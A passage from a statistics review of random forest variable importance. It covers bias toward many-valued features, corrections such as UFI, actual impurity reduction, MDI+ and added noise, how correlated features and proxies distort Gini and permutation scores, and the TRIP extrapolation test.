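The simulation is a flawed test of bias, because any score biased against many-valued features does well on it. This seems to have happened in Loecher's rerun, where a version equivalent to UFI reached 0.78 and adding the $N/(N-1)$ correction raised this to 0.92, the best result of all. But Loecher's earlier paper found that the doubly corrected score is biased again and gives distorted rankings that depend on the number of categories. It subtracts too much from noise features, and most from those that trees split on most often. In this simulation, the features that trees split on most often were never the informative ones.

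The corrections appear to help on real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census data on 5,000 people and predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Gini importance ranked the random column third and put the survey weight, which records how many people a respondent represents, in the top three as well. UFI scored the random column close to zero and ranked the survey weight last. In Loecher's Titanic example, two of the three out-of-bag versions scored the passenger ID at effectively zero, and the third gave it a negative score.

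The main remaining weakness is variance. Loecher found, as did Zhou and Hooker, that the scores of noise features still varied more for those with more categories. A 20-category noise feature can therefore still rank first in a single data set, as it can with permutation importance. UFI also needs out-of-bag observations in both children of every split, which fully grown trees may not have.

### Subtracting the score of a useless copy

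Another approach is to estimate how much importance a feature would get if it were useless, and subtract that amount. Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto proposed doing this with pseudo-variables in 2008, and Loh and Zhou (2021) describe the procedure in *Variable Importance Scores*. The analyst shuffles the rows of the whole feature table, attaches this shuffled copy to the original table, and grows a forest on all $2p$ columns. Each copied feature has the same values as its original, and the copies keep their correlations with one another, but none of them is related to the response. The corrected score is the Gini importance of the original feature minus that of its copy. The analyst repeats the procedure with new shuffles to reduce the randomness, and each shuffle requires a new forest with twice the original number of columns.

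Nembrini and colleagues made the idea practical. They use a single shuffle and store only the shuffled row order, so the copies take up almost no memory. *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* gives the score, called actual impurity reduction, as

$$\mathrm{AIR}(X_j)=\mathrm{Imp}(X_j)-\mathrm{Imp}(X_j^{\mathrm{perm}}).$$

A feature that is independent of the response and of the other features is interchangeable with its copy, so its score averages zero. The method works for classification, regression and survival forests. Nembrini and colleagues report that it removes the preference for features with many categories and for common genetic variants, and that it is almost as fast as ordinary Gini importance. It is available in ranger, which makes it the easiest of these corrections to use in R.

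The correction adds noise because its score is the difference between two random quantities and depends on one particular shuffle. Loh and Zhou averaged the score over 100 runs in their real-data examples, and argue that this averaging cancels the time saved. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the correction scored 0.56 and 0.73 in the two classification tests, well below MDI-oob and UFI. Zhou and Hooker found a smaller gap. They simulated ten features of which only a binary one had a weak effect, and limited the trees to a depth of ten. In regression, the binary feature's average rank was 10 (the worst possible) by Gini importance, 2.5 by the Nembrini correction, 1.8 by cforest and 1.6 by UFI.

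In deep trees, the copy's importance may also be a poor estimate of the bias in an informative feature's importance. Suppose a tree splits on an informative binary feature at the root. The feature is then constant in every later node and can gain no more importance, but its copy can still gain importance from splits on noise all the way down. Subtracting that importance makes the informative feature look weaker than it is. Because the trees also split on the copies, it seems wise to grow a separate forest for predictions.

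Loh and Zhou shuffle the response instead of the features. Their method, GUIDE, grows a single tree with four levels of splits, chooses each splitting feature by chi-squared tests, and adds up a feature's test statistics over the nodes. It then repeats the analysis on 300 data sets with shuffled responses and divides each feature's original score by its average score on those data sets. This gives features of different types the same expected score when none of them matters. The same calibration would work for Gini importance or any other score, but it would require refitting the model 300 times.

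### Replacing the tree with a regularised regression

Agarwal and colleagues proposed MDI+ in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023). The method uses the fact that a tree is also a linear regression. Each split becomes a column that takes one value for observations entering the left child, another for those entering the right, and zero for observations that never reach the node. Ordinary least squares on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions. The Gini importance of $X_j$ measures how well the columns from splits on $X_j$ fit the in-bag responses.

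This view suggests several repairs, which *Local MDI+* (2025) lists as steps:

1. Build the columns for both in-bag and out-of-bag observations, and add the original feature $X_j$ as a further column.
2. Fit a regularised generalised linear model, such as ridge regression, in place of least squares.
3. Predict the response with every column that does not involve $X_j$ held at its mean.
4. Measure how closely these partial predictions match the true responses.

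Shrinkage reduces the influence of splits that separate only a few observations. For the last step, Agarwal and colleagues use leave-one-out predictions, which exclude each observation from the fit used to predict it. With least squares, in-bag observations and no added column, the procedure reduces to ordinary Gini importance, as *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) also notes.

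Agarwal and colleagues tested the repairs separately in simulations where the features explained 10% to 80% of the variance. In forests with at least five observations per leaf, adding the original feature and using leave-one-out predictions improved the ranking even with least squares. Least squares could be unstable, probably because a fully grown tree has almost as many splits as observations. Ridge regression restored the gains.

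MDI+ also addresses problems other than the preference for many-valued features. For example, the added column helps with smooth effects, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The score depends on the analyst's choice of model, penalty and measure of fit, so two analysts can report different MDI+ scores for the same forest.

### Adding noise to categorical features

Li and Melikechi propose a much simpler correction that needs no new software. They number the categories of each categorical feature and add to every value a random number drawn uniformly between −0.0001 and 0.0001. All the values are then different, so a binary feature has as many possible splits as a continuous one. The noise is too small to mix up the categories, so a binary feature can still be split between 0 and 1.

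In their example $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, adding noise to the binary $Z$ raises its share of the importance from one third to one half, equal to that of the continuous $X$. The total importance still equals the full variance of the response, and the two features now split the part due to $\varepsilon$ equally. So the method equalises the bias but does not remove it. Noise features still get positive scores, so unlike with UFI, zero does not separate useful features from useless ones.

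Importance scores that are equally biased across features may be enough for ranking them. Li and Melikechi simulated 200 observations of 25 continuous and 25 binary features, where five of each kind were informative, and counted how often an informative feature outscored a noise feature. In the correlated settings, each continuous feature had a correlation of 0.71 with one binary feature.

| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
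|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Noise added once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| New noise for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| cforest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The plain forest's score of 0.80 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a forest would score if it ranked the features perfectly within each type but placed every continuous feature above every binary one. The advantage of added noise over UFI is small compared with the standard deviation between data sets, which was about 0.05. Li and Melikechi recommend adding the noise once, before training, because adding new noise for each tree brings only a small further gain and requires changing the forest software.

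Results were almost identical for noise limits from 0.000001 to 0.1, and prediction error was essentially unchanged on 51 benchmark data sets. The method did not improve the rankings from XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, but those rankings were less biased to begin with.

The effect was large in the bladder cancer data, where tumour stage is one of 425 features. The table shows the rank of tumour stage over 50 random seeds.

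| Method | Median rank | Middle half of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 36 | 15 to 67 |
| Noise added | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| UFI | 2.5 | 1 to 8 |
| cforest | 40.5 | 25 to 60 |

Medical knowledge suggests that stage should rank highly, but not necessarily first, so this case does not show whether adding noise works better than UFI. The result for cforest is puzzling because its tests do not favour continuous features. cforest measures importance by permutation, which may explain part of the difference.

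Li and Melikechi also tested the method on seven public data sets by adding a shuffled copy of every feature and counting any selected copy as an error. They used integrated path stability selection to choose features from the importance scores, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries on average.

| Data set | Copies added | Copies selected, plain forest | Copies selected, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
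| Biodegradation | 41 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Cylinder banding | 35 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 25 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| German credit | 20 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Titanic | 8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Reducing false selections is of little use if the procedure also misses the real features. In the original cylinder banding data, which concern a printing defect, the forest with added noise selected all five process controls. The plain forest selected none of them and chose the customer's name, which has 71 values and acts much like a record number. But in the hypothyroid data, both added noise and UFI dropped two clinically informative features that the plain forest had kept, including whether the patient was taking thyroxine.

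Numbering the categories has its own drawback when they have no natural order. With categories coded 0, 1 and 2, a single cut cannot separate category 1 from the other two. Users of scikit-learn already face this problem, but users of randomForest, which can search all groupings, would lose the ability to make that separation in one split.

### A comparison across methods

Loh and Zhou compared the bias of 12 importance methods, including their own GUIDE. They call a method unbiased if all features have the same average score when none of them is related to the response. Their main test used 1,000 simulated data sets of 400 observations and 11 features: two binary, two with ten categories and seven continuous, some of them correlated. These were the results for the tree-based methods closest to the subject here:

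| Method | Average scores when no feature matters |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance, randomForest | Higher for correlated features |
| Nembrini correction, ranger | Equal, but with unequal spread |
| Permutation importance, cforest | Higher for correlated features |
| Conditional permutation importance, cforest | Equal, with slightly unequal spread |
| Random-path importance, randomForestSRC | Lower for binary and categorical features |
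| GUIDE | Equal |

Gradient boosting and the R package rpart, two popular tree methods that score features by impurity decreases, favoured the ten-category features. A second test, which shuffled the responses in data on 31,461 COVID-19 patients, again found equal average scores only for the Nembrini correction, conditional permutation importance and GUIDE. With 1,000 repetitions, such tests detect even tiny differences, so a method that fails them may still be good enough in practice.

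The earlier result that the permutation importance of noise features averages zero requires independent features. Three of the continuous features in this simulation had pairwise correlations of 0.9, so the bias of ordinary permutation importance does not contradict that result.

The bias also affected the rankings when a feature was relevant. In one experiment, a binary feature explained about 1% of the variance. The Nembrini correction, GUIDE and both versions of cforest ranked it first more often than any other feature. Permutation importance from randomForest did not, because it favoured the three correlated noise features. In another experiment, the response depended on a binary feature and a ten-category feature only through an exclusive-or interaction. The same four methods gave these two features the highest median scores, while randomForest gave them low ones.

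### Correlation between features

None of these corrections separates a feature's own contribution from what it shares with other features. Choosing features by a test, scoring splits on out-of-bag observations, subtracting the score of a shuffled copy, MDI+ and adding noise all leave proxy features with positive scores. A proxy is also associated with the response in fresh data, so its splits still score well on out-of-bag observations. Its shuffled copy loses that association, so subtracting the copy's score does not cancel the proxy's score. Li and colleagues, and Zhou and Hooker, leave the problem for future work. In Loh and Zhou's comparison, only conditional permutation importance is designed to address it, by changing how features are shuffled.

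In Loh and Zhou's experiments, when the response depended on only one of the three highly correlated features, 11 of the 12 methods, including the unbiased ones, gave all three the highest median scores. Gradient boosting instead ranked the ten-category noise features higher.

They also compared importance scores with two measures of predictive value in data on the salaries of 263 baseball players. Marginal predictive value is how much a feature reduces prediction error when used alone, and conditional predictive value is how much it reduces the error when added to all the others. The number of times a player had batted in his career had a high marginal value but a negative conditional one, because the other career statistics already contained the same information. Across the 22 features, scores from the Nembrini correction correlated at 0.97 with marginal value and only 0.18 with conditional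 value.

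## What correlated features do to both scores

In Breiman's diabetes data, feature 8 has the second-highest permutation importance but adds almost nothing to a forest that already uses feature 2. Breiman explains this with an extreme case. Suppose two features are identical and informative. A random forest splits on each about equally often, so shuffling either one does the same damage and both look important, yet a forest that has one of them gains nothing from the other. (One sentence in his paper names feature 6 as the redundant feature, but his error rates show that he meant feature 8.)

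Correlation can distort importance scores in two opposite ways. Features that carry the same information share the credit for it, so each can look weaker than it would alone. A feature with no effect of its own gains credit when it is a proxy for one that has an effect. Early simulation studies found one effect or the other, so their results seemed contradictory. Biau and Scornet review a study in which both scores got worse at finding relevant features as correlation increased, while Strobl and colleagues reported that permutation importance overestimates correlated features.

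### How correlated features share credit

Gregorutti and colleagues derived the size of the sharing effect for Gaussian features. In an additive model, permutation importance estimates twice the variance of a feature's own term, whether or not the features are correlated. If the regression function is linear and $X_j$ has coefficient $a_j$ and variance 1, this value is $2a_j^2$.

Now take $p$ features with variance 1, a correlation of $c$ between every pair, and the same covariance $t$ with the response. By symmetry they all have the same coefficient $a$. The covariance of $X_j$ with the response includes $a$ from $X_j$ itself and $ca$ from each of the other $p-1$ features:

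$$t=a+(p-1)\,c\,a=a\,(1-c+pc).$$

Solving for $a$ gives the score:

$$\mathrm{PI}^*(X_j)=2a^2=2\left(\frac{t}{1-c+pc}\right)^2.$$

A feature with no correlated partners would score $2t^2$. The table shows how much of that score each feature keeps in a group.

| Features in the group | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 4 | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 100% | 3% | 1% |

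Correlation between features lowers their total permutation importance. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores of four features add up to only 29% of what one of them would score alone, although the four together explain 8% more variance than one does. When one feature is shuffled, the other three keep their true values, so the prediction changes only about a quarter as much, and squaring the error shrinks the effect further. Every feature in the group can therefore look unimportant even if the forest depends on the group.

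The table holds $t$ fixed, so it compares features that are equally informative on their own. For features with equal coefficients, correlation does not change the target. This explains part of the disagreement between the early studies. Strobl and colleagues judged the scores against coefficients, whereas Toloşi and Lengauer, whose observations Gregorutti and colleagues set out to explain, were concerned with how well each feature discriminates between classes.

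Sharing can also change the ranking. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the response. Any independent feature whose covariance with the response exceeds 0.37 then outranks both. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recursive feature elimination, which drops the lowest-scoring feature, grows a new forest, recomputes the scores and repeats. In their example, the data contain such a pair and four independent features whose covariance with the response is 0.6. By the formula, the independent features each score 0.72 and the correlated ones 0.27. Once the procedure drops one of the pair, the other rises from fifth place to first, with a score of 0.98.

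Recomputing the scores can reduce error substantially even when correlations are small. In a simulation with 100 observations and 200 features, forests limited to the two best features misclassified 23% of new observations when the ranking stayed fixed and 4.2% when the scores were recomputed.

The formula describes the true regression function, but Gregorutti and colleagues found that trained forests also followed it closely, both when they varied the correlation between two features from 0 to 1 and when they varied the size of the group from 2 to 62. They averaged the scores over 100 simulations.

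Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two features have a correlation of −0.9 and each has a covariance of 0.2 with a response of variance 1, each feature has a coefficient of 2 and a score of 8, which is eight times the variance of the response. The scores are this large because the two features nearly cancel in the real data, and shuffling one removes the cancellation.

Credit sharing also occurs in genetics, where neighbouring markers on a chromosome are often correlated because people inherit them together. In *Performance of random forest when SNPs are in linkage disequilibrium*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2009) grew forests on 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 250 without, using 100 markers near the risk gene APOE. One marker, a close stand-in for the APOE risk variant, ranked third with a permutation importance of 0.28. When the researchers added three markers correlated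 with it, its importance fell to 0.15 and its rank to ninth, even though it had by far the strongest association with the disease when each marker was tested separately.

They also tried growing each tree only on markers that were uncorrelated with one another, and averaging a marker's score only over the trees that contained it. This brought the score back to 0.32, but the marker ranked eleventh because other scores rose too.

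A feature that is a function of other features can lose almost all of its importance score. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data set with seven measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties. Compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter, helps to distinguish the varieties when used alone, but its permutation importance is close to zero because area and perimeter are also in the data.

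### A feature with no effect and a high score

The best-known demonstration of proxy credit is a simulation by Strobl and colleagues with twelve features and the response

$$Y=5X_1+5X_2+2X_3+0X_4-5X_5-5X_6-2X_7+\varepsilon.$$

The features X8 to X12 also have no effect. All twelve features have variance 1. The first four have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and the rest are independent. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) repeated the simulation with 500 data sets of 2,000 observations each, using ordinary forests and conditional inference forests.

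| Feature | Coefficient | Correlated group | Correlation with response | Permutation target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 5 | Yes | 0.82 | 50 |
| X3 | 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 8 |
| X4 | 0 | Yes | 0.78 | 0 |
| X5, X6 | −5 | No | −0.36 | 50 |
| X7 | −2 | No | −0.15 | 8 |
| X8 to X12 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

The last column is twice the squared coefficient, the score each feature would get from the true regression function. X4 is strongly correlated with the response because it is correlated with X1, X2 and X3. Its covariance with the response is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, and dividing by the response's standard deviation of 13.8 gives a correlation of 0.78. The average in the simulated data was 0.79.

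In both studies, X4 had a higher permutation importance than X8 to X12, although none of these features has an effect. Nicodemus and colleagues found that at mtry = 1, the correlated features scored higher than the uncorrelated ones regardless of their coefficients. At mtry = 8, X3 and X4 scored lower relative to the features with large coefficients, but correlated features often still scored higher than uncorrelated ones. The two kinds of forest ranked the features in the same order.

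The advantage of the proxy, X4, begins at the root, where the algorithm compares features one at a time, using only each feature's marginal association with the response. This association is almost as strong for X4 as for X1, and much stronger than for X5. With mtry = 3, the algorithm draws X4 without X1, X2 or X3 in 28 of the 220 possible draws, or 13%, and then almost always splits the root on X4. With mtry = 8, it does so in only 8 of 495 draws, or 1.6%. A larger mtry therefore reduces the number of root splits on X4, but those splits go to other features in its correlated group. At mtry = 8, only one draw in 495 leaves out all four correlated features and gives X5 or X6 a chance.

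With mtry = 1, the algorithm draws only one candidate feature at each node, so in an ordinary forest X4 is as likely as X1 to split any node. Wherever the algorithm draws X4, the tree uses it as a substitute for the features that matter.

Further down the tree, each choice depends on the earlier splits in the same branch, so X4 has less to add once a branch has split on X1 and X2. Strobl and colleagues found that the correlated features lost most of their advantage when they counted all splits, though trees still chose X3 and X4 more often than X7 and X8. Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees and found that they chose X5 and X6 slightly more often overall than the correlated features, which compete with one another. The number of splits is a poor guide to permutation importance because a split near the root affects many more observations than one near a leaf.

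### Why the forest gives X4 credit

The true regression function does not use X4, so shuffling X4 would leave its predictions unchanged. The importance assigned to X4 must therefore come from how the forest approximates that function.

A simple calculation shows how little pressure there is on the forest to get the coefficients right. Replace the correct expression $5X_1+5X_2+2X_3$ with $3(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)$, which gives the same weight to all four correlated features. The difference between the two is

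$$2X_1+2X_2-X_3-3X_4.$$

Its weights sum to zero, so most of it cancels when the features move together. Its variance is (1 − 0.9) × (4 + 4 + 1 + 9) = 1.8, about 1% of the variance of the response. The two models predict almost equally well, but their permutation scores differ a lot.

| Feature | True function | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 50 | 19.2 |
| X3 | 8 | 17.4 |
| X4 | 0 | 16.2 |

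With equal weights, X4 scores higher than the other features without an effect. It also scores higher than X7, which has a real effect and a score of 8.

With limited data, a forest faces the same problem as a linear model. Nicodemus and colleagues trained each tree on 63.2% of 2,000 observations and set the minimum node size to 20. That allows about six levels of even splits, one for each of the six features that matter. Trees this shallow cannot separate the effects of X1 to X4, so they can only split on whichever of the four is available and looks best.

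Equal weights do not explain why X1 scores higher than X5, whose coefficient is the same size. The trees probably split on the correlated group first, which leaves fewer observations for learning the effect of X5. The forest then underestimates that effect, so shuffling X5 raises the prediction error too little.

This also explains why the simulations by Gregorutti and colleagues agreed so well with their formula. All the features in their correlated groups had equal coefficients, so a forest that divides its splits evenly within the group comes close to the true function. X4 scores too high because its coefficient differs from those of its neighbours. The excess should shrink as the forest approaches the true function, which requires more data and a large enough mtry.

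### Testing the null-hypothesis argument

Strobl and colleagues attribute the high scores of correlated features partly to how often trees choose them for early splits and partly to the shuffling itself. They compare the shuffling to a permutation test whose null hypothesis is that the feature is independent of both the response and the other features. They conclude that correlation with the other features is enough to raise the score.

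With the true regression function, X4 has a score of exactly zero even though it violates the null hypothesis in both respects. A permutation test can detect only violations that affect its test statistic, which here is the error of one prediction function.

Nicodemus and colleagues also ran a more direct test by setting all the coefficients to zero, so that no feature was related to the response. X1 to X4 still had correlations of 0.9 with one another. According to the argument, the correlated features should have positive scores in this situation. In ordinary forests, their scores were only about 0.014 higher than those of the uncorrelated features. In conditional inference forests with mtry at 3 or 8, the difference was less than 0.0005.

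An inflation of 0.014 is tiny compared with the targets of 8 and 50 in the original simulation, but the response in the null case is pure noise with a variance of at most 0.5, and 0.014 is a few per cent of that. Some inflation is expected when features are correlated, because shuffling one of them moves observations into sparsely populated regions, where an overfitted tree's predictions tend to be more extreme. Loh and Zhou's comparison also showed inflation.

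Correlation between features produces very little importance by itself. It matters mainly when some of the correlated features are informative and the forest splits on their proxies. The shuffling method then affects how much credit a proxy gets. If X4 were shuffled only among observations with similar values of X1, X2 and X3, as in the conditional method that Strobl and colleagues propose, the predictions would change less than if it were shuffled across all observations.

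In the null case, scaling the scores (dividing each by its standard error) clearly inflated those of the correlated noise features relative to the others. In the original simulation, scaling instead favoured X5 and X6, because trees split on them more often and their scores had smaller standard errors.

### Gini importance under correlation

Gini importance also divides credit among correlated features, but without losing as much of it as permutation importance does. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), completely redundant features share their group's importance equally. Four identical copies therefore each get about a quarter of the group's Gini importance. By the formula above, the permutation importance of each copy falls to a sixteenth of what one copy would score alone.

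The equal division holds only on average over many trees. In the model with two correlated features that Scornet analyses, $Y=X_1+X_2+\alpha X_3+\varepsilon$, the score of X1 depends on whether a tree splits on it before or after X2. The gap between the two possible scores is

$$\frac13\left(1-\frac{1}{4^{\beta}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the correlation between X1 and X2, which equals $1-1/4^\beta$. As the correlation approaches 1, the gap approaches 1/3, the whole importance of the pair. One tree can thus give nearly everything to X1 while an equally good tree gives nearly everything to X2.

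Positive correlation between X1 and X2 also makes trees more likely to split on them. If all three features were independent, the root would split on X3 whenever the absolute value of its coefficient exceeded 1. When X1 and X2 are positively correlated, this threshold rises to 2, because a split on X1 also separates high values of X2 from low ones. The pair's total importance equals the variance of $X_1+X_2$, so it rises too, from 0.167 for independent features to 0.292 at a correlation of 0.75.

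Scornet notes that negative correlation, or coefficients of opposite sign, would reverse this effect. In the twelve-feature simulation, the terms for X1, X2 and X3 have a combined variance of 135, whereas those for X5, X6 and X7, with coefficients of the same size, have a combined variance of 54. If the coefficient of X2 were −5 instead of 5, the combined variance of the first three terms would fall to 9. X1 would then have a correlation of only 0.29 with the response, compared with an absolute correlation of 0.63 for X5. The trees would prefer the uncorrelated features at the root, so the simulation's preference for correlated features is not a general rule.

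When no feature matters, Gini importance gives uncorrelated features higher scores than correlated ones. Nicodemus and Malley (2009) compared the two scores in this case in *Predictor correlation impacts machine learning algorithms*. Nicodemus and colleagues summarise the result as showing that permutation importance was unbiased but Gini importance was not. Competition for splits can explain the difference. Suppose a forest has three continuous noise features, two of them identical, and compares all three at every node. The independent feature is chosen for about half the splits, and each of the identical features for about a quarter. Because every split on noise adds to Gini importance, the independent feature gets about twice the score of either copy.

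Proxies can even score higher than the influential features they are correlated with. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated 1,000 observations from $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, along with three proxies that had no effect on $Y$. Each proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the other two and with both $X_1$ and $X_2$. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ also had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they had the highest Gini importance. When that correlation was 0.5, all three proxies scored higher than $X_1$ and $X_2$, on average over 1,000 simulations.

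The covariances with the response explain the reversal. Each proxy has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with the response, while X1 has a covariance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 in the first case and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in the second. In the second case, each proxy alone is a better predictor than X1 because it contains information about both X1 and X2. The example is extreme, since the average of the three proxies has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1+X_2$, so a forest could predict almost as well without the two features that generate the response.

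Fröhlich and colleagues argue that changing how features are shuffled after training may not be enough in such cases, because the trees have already split on the wrong features. They instead reweight the observations at each node so that the feature being considered is no longer correlated with the others. Stronger reweighting made the real features easier to identify but reduced predictive accuracy.

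### Bias or useful information

Whether crediting proxies counts as bias depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. Strobl and colleagues compared the scores with the coefficients used to generate the data, and by that standard X4 should score zero. Nicodemus and colleagues, including Strobl, questioned whether a forest should be expected to reproduce the coefficients of a linear model. They found that permutation importance lies between the coefficients from single-feature regressions, where X4's is 10.8, and those from a regression on all twelve features, where X4's is zero.

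Strobl also co-wrote *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014), which calls high scores for proxies "not outright wrong" because there is more than one concept of importance. In the letter's example, hospitals with clean floors assess the health of unborn babies more accurately, but only because they also tend to have well-trained staff. Floor cleanliness is still a useful predictor if nobody has recorded the staff's training.

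Zhou and colleagues correct the scores upwards, aiming to restore importance that a feature loses to the features correlated with it. To score a feature, they remove those correlated features and measure how much accuracy improves when the feature is added to the ones that remain. In the wheat data, this substantially raised the scores of area, perimeter and the length of the kernel's groove, and gave compactness a small positive score. Strobl and colleagues aim instead to remove importance that comes from a feature's correlation with others. Both corrections make sense, but Strobl and colleagues measure what a feature adds to its correlated features, while Zhou and colleagues measure what it could contribute without them.

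Giving credit to proxies can be an advantage in genetic screening. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that markers are usually correlated because they lie close together on a chromosome. If a marker scores highly only because it is near a causal variant, researchers can still use it to find the right region to study in more detail. Nicodemus and colleagues consider the ordinary score better suited to large screening studies, and a conditional score better for small studies that aim to separate influential features from their proxies.

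Simulations by Meng and colleagues support this reply, with a qualification. They counted a shortlist as successful if, for every risk marker, it included either that marker or one correlated with it. Adding correlated markers made success less likely for lists shorter than about 20 markers, because the markers shared credit and took up places on the list. It made success more likely for longer lists, because more markers counted as a hit for each region.

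Whether a marker is a proxy also depends on which variants the data include. The high-scoring marker in the Alzheimer data was itself a proxy for the APOE variant, which was not in the data set. If the data had included that variant, the marker might have added little further information, although its association with the disease would have been just as strong.

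## Shuffled rows that could not occur, and conditional alternatives

Permutation importance measures a forest's errors on rows that combine one observation's value of $X_j$ with another observation's values of the other features. These rows are as plausible as the real ones if the features are independent, but if the features are strongly correlated, many of the rows could not occur, and the forest has no training data like them. Proxy features get much of their importance from such rows, because how a forest divides its splits among correlated features hardly affects its predictions for real rows but strongly affects its predictions for shuffled ones.

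### Two trees that agree only on real people

Suppose six people all left school at 18. The three younger ones have a blood pressure of 115, and the three older ones have 135. One tree splits at age 40, and another splits at 22 years since leaving school. Both trees predict all six blood pressures correctly. The table shows what they predict after the years since leaving school are shuffled.

| Person | Age | Years since school | Shuffled years | Age tree | Years tree |
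|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 42 | 115 | 135 |
| 2 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 47 | 115 | 135 |
| 4 | 55 | 37 | 2 | 135 | 115 |
| 5 | 60 | 42 | 37 | 135 | 135 |
| 6 | 65 | 47 | 7 | 135 | 115 |

After the shuffle, Person 1 is a 20-year-old who left school 42 years ago. The trees' predictions for this person differ by 20 points, and no observation could show which is right. The shuffle leaves the age tree's error at zero and raises the years tree's mean squared error to 4 × 400/6 = 267. A forest with equal numbers of both trees gives years since school a score of 133. The data would be the same whether blood pressure really depends only on age, in which case the score should be 0, or only on years since school, in which case it should be 267.

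Real features are rarely this dependent, but shuffling can still produce many strange rows. If two normally distributed features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45. Shuffling one of them raises this to 1.41. The two features then differ by more than three times the original 0.45 in about a third of the shuffled rows, compared with 0.3% of the real rows. At a correlation of 0.95, the share of shuffled rows beyond three original standard deviations rises to half.

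*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

### Simulations of extrapolation

Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data. Hooker and Mentch studied it by averaging the predictions of 100 random forests trained on 200 observations of two features, X1 and X2, with a correlation of 0.9. Only X1 affected the response. Among the data points, the predictions depended almost entirely on X1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also rose with X2.

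Each leaf is a rectangle, and a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training observations. It can extend towards observations with a similar X1 or towards those with a similar X2, so the prediction in the corner is an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on the tree.

In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten features between 0 and 1 and a linear response with little noise. X1 to X5 all had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients between 0 and 1.5. With 2,000 observations and independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above X3, X4 and X5, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked all the features correctly. It also has to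 predict the impossible rows, but its straight-line extrapolation is right here because the true response is linear.

In a variant where X1 and X2 had smaller coefficients than X3 to X5, even weak correlation made X1 and X2 look more important in small samples. This error disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the error shrank and was still present at 5,000 observations.

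Extrapolation explains how a useless feature can gain importance at the expense of a correlated useful one, but not why two equally useful features should both gain importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest that correlated features with effects in the same direction produce a stronger joint signal, so trees split on them more often and learn their effects more accurately. The forest would then underestimate the effects of the other features, as it seems to do in the twelve-feature simulation of Strobl and colleagues.

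### The TRIP test

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for extrapolation that does not require modelling how the features depend on one another. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers, independent of everything else. After shuffling a feature, the analyst calculates each shuffled row's average distance from the training observations in the same leaf. In the example above, the years tree puts the shuffled person 1 in a leaf with people aged 55 to 65, so the distance is large. The test compares these distances with those obtained by shuffling the random column, and a low p-value indicates extrapolation.

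In simulations with 500 observations, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for the independent features was above 0.5. The test also detected two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were ambiguous, with p-values mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, but the importance scores were hardly inflated.

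Foote and Krizanc judged the test by whether low p-values coincided with a large gap between ordinary permutation importance and conditional importance, which is computed by shuffling a feature only among similar observations. They treat the conditional score as the truth, which is debatable. In one simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated blocks and the other two were independent. Ordinary importance ranked the independent features last, and conditional importance ranked them first. If all eight features had the same coefficient, as in the linear model used for the first simulation, neither ranking would match the coefficients.

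The test also loses power as the number of features grows, because all distances become similar. With 50 to 150 observations, this happened well before the number of features reached 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few components. They reduced 630 genes in a prostate cancer data set to seven components, but the importance scores then describe components instead of genes.

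### Three terms in the limit

Bénard and colleagues show that permutation importance is hard to interpret when features are dependent, even if extrapolation is not a problem. They analyse the ideal case in which every combination of feature values can occur and the forest has unlimited data.

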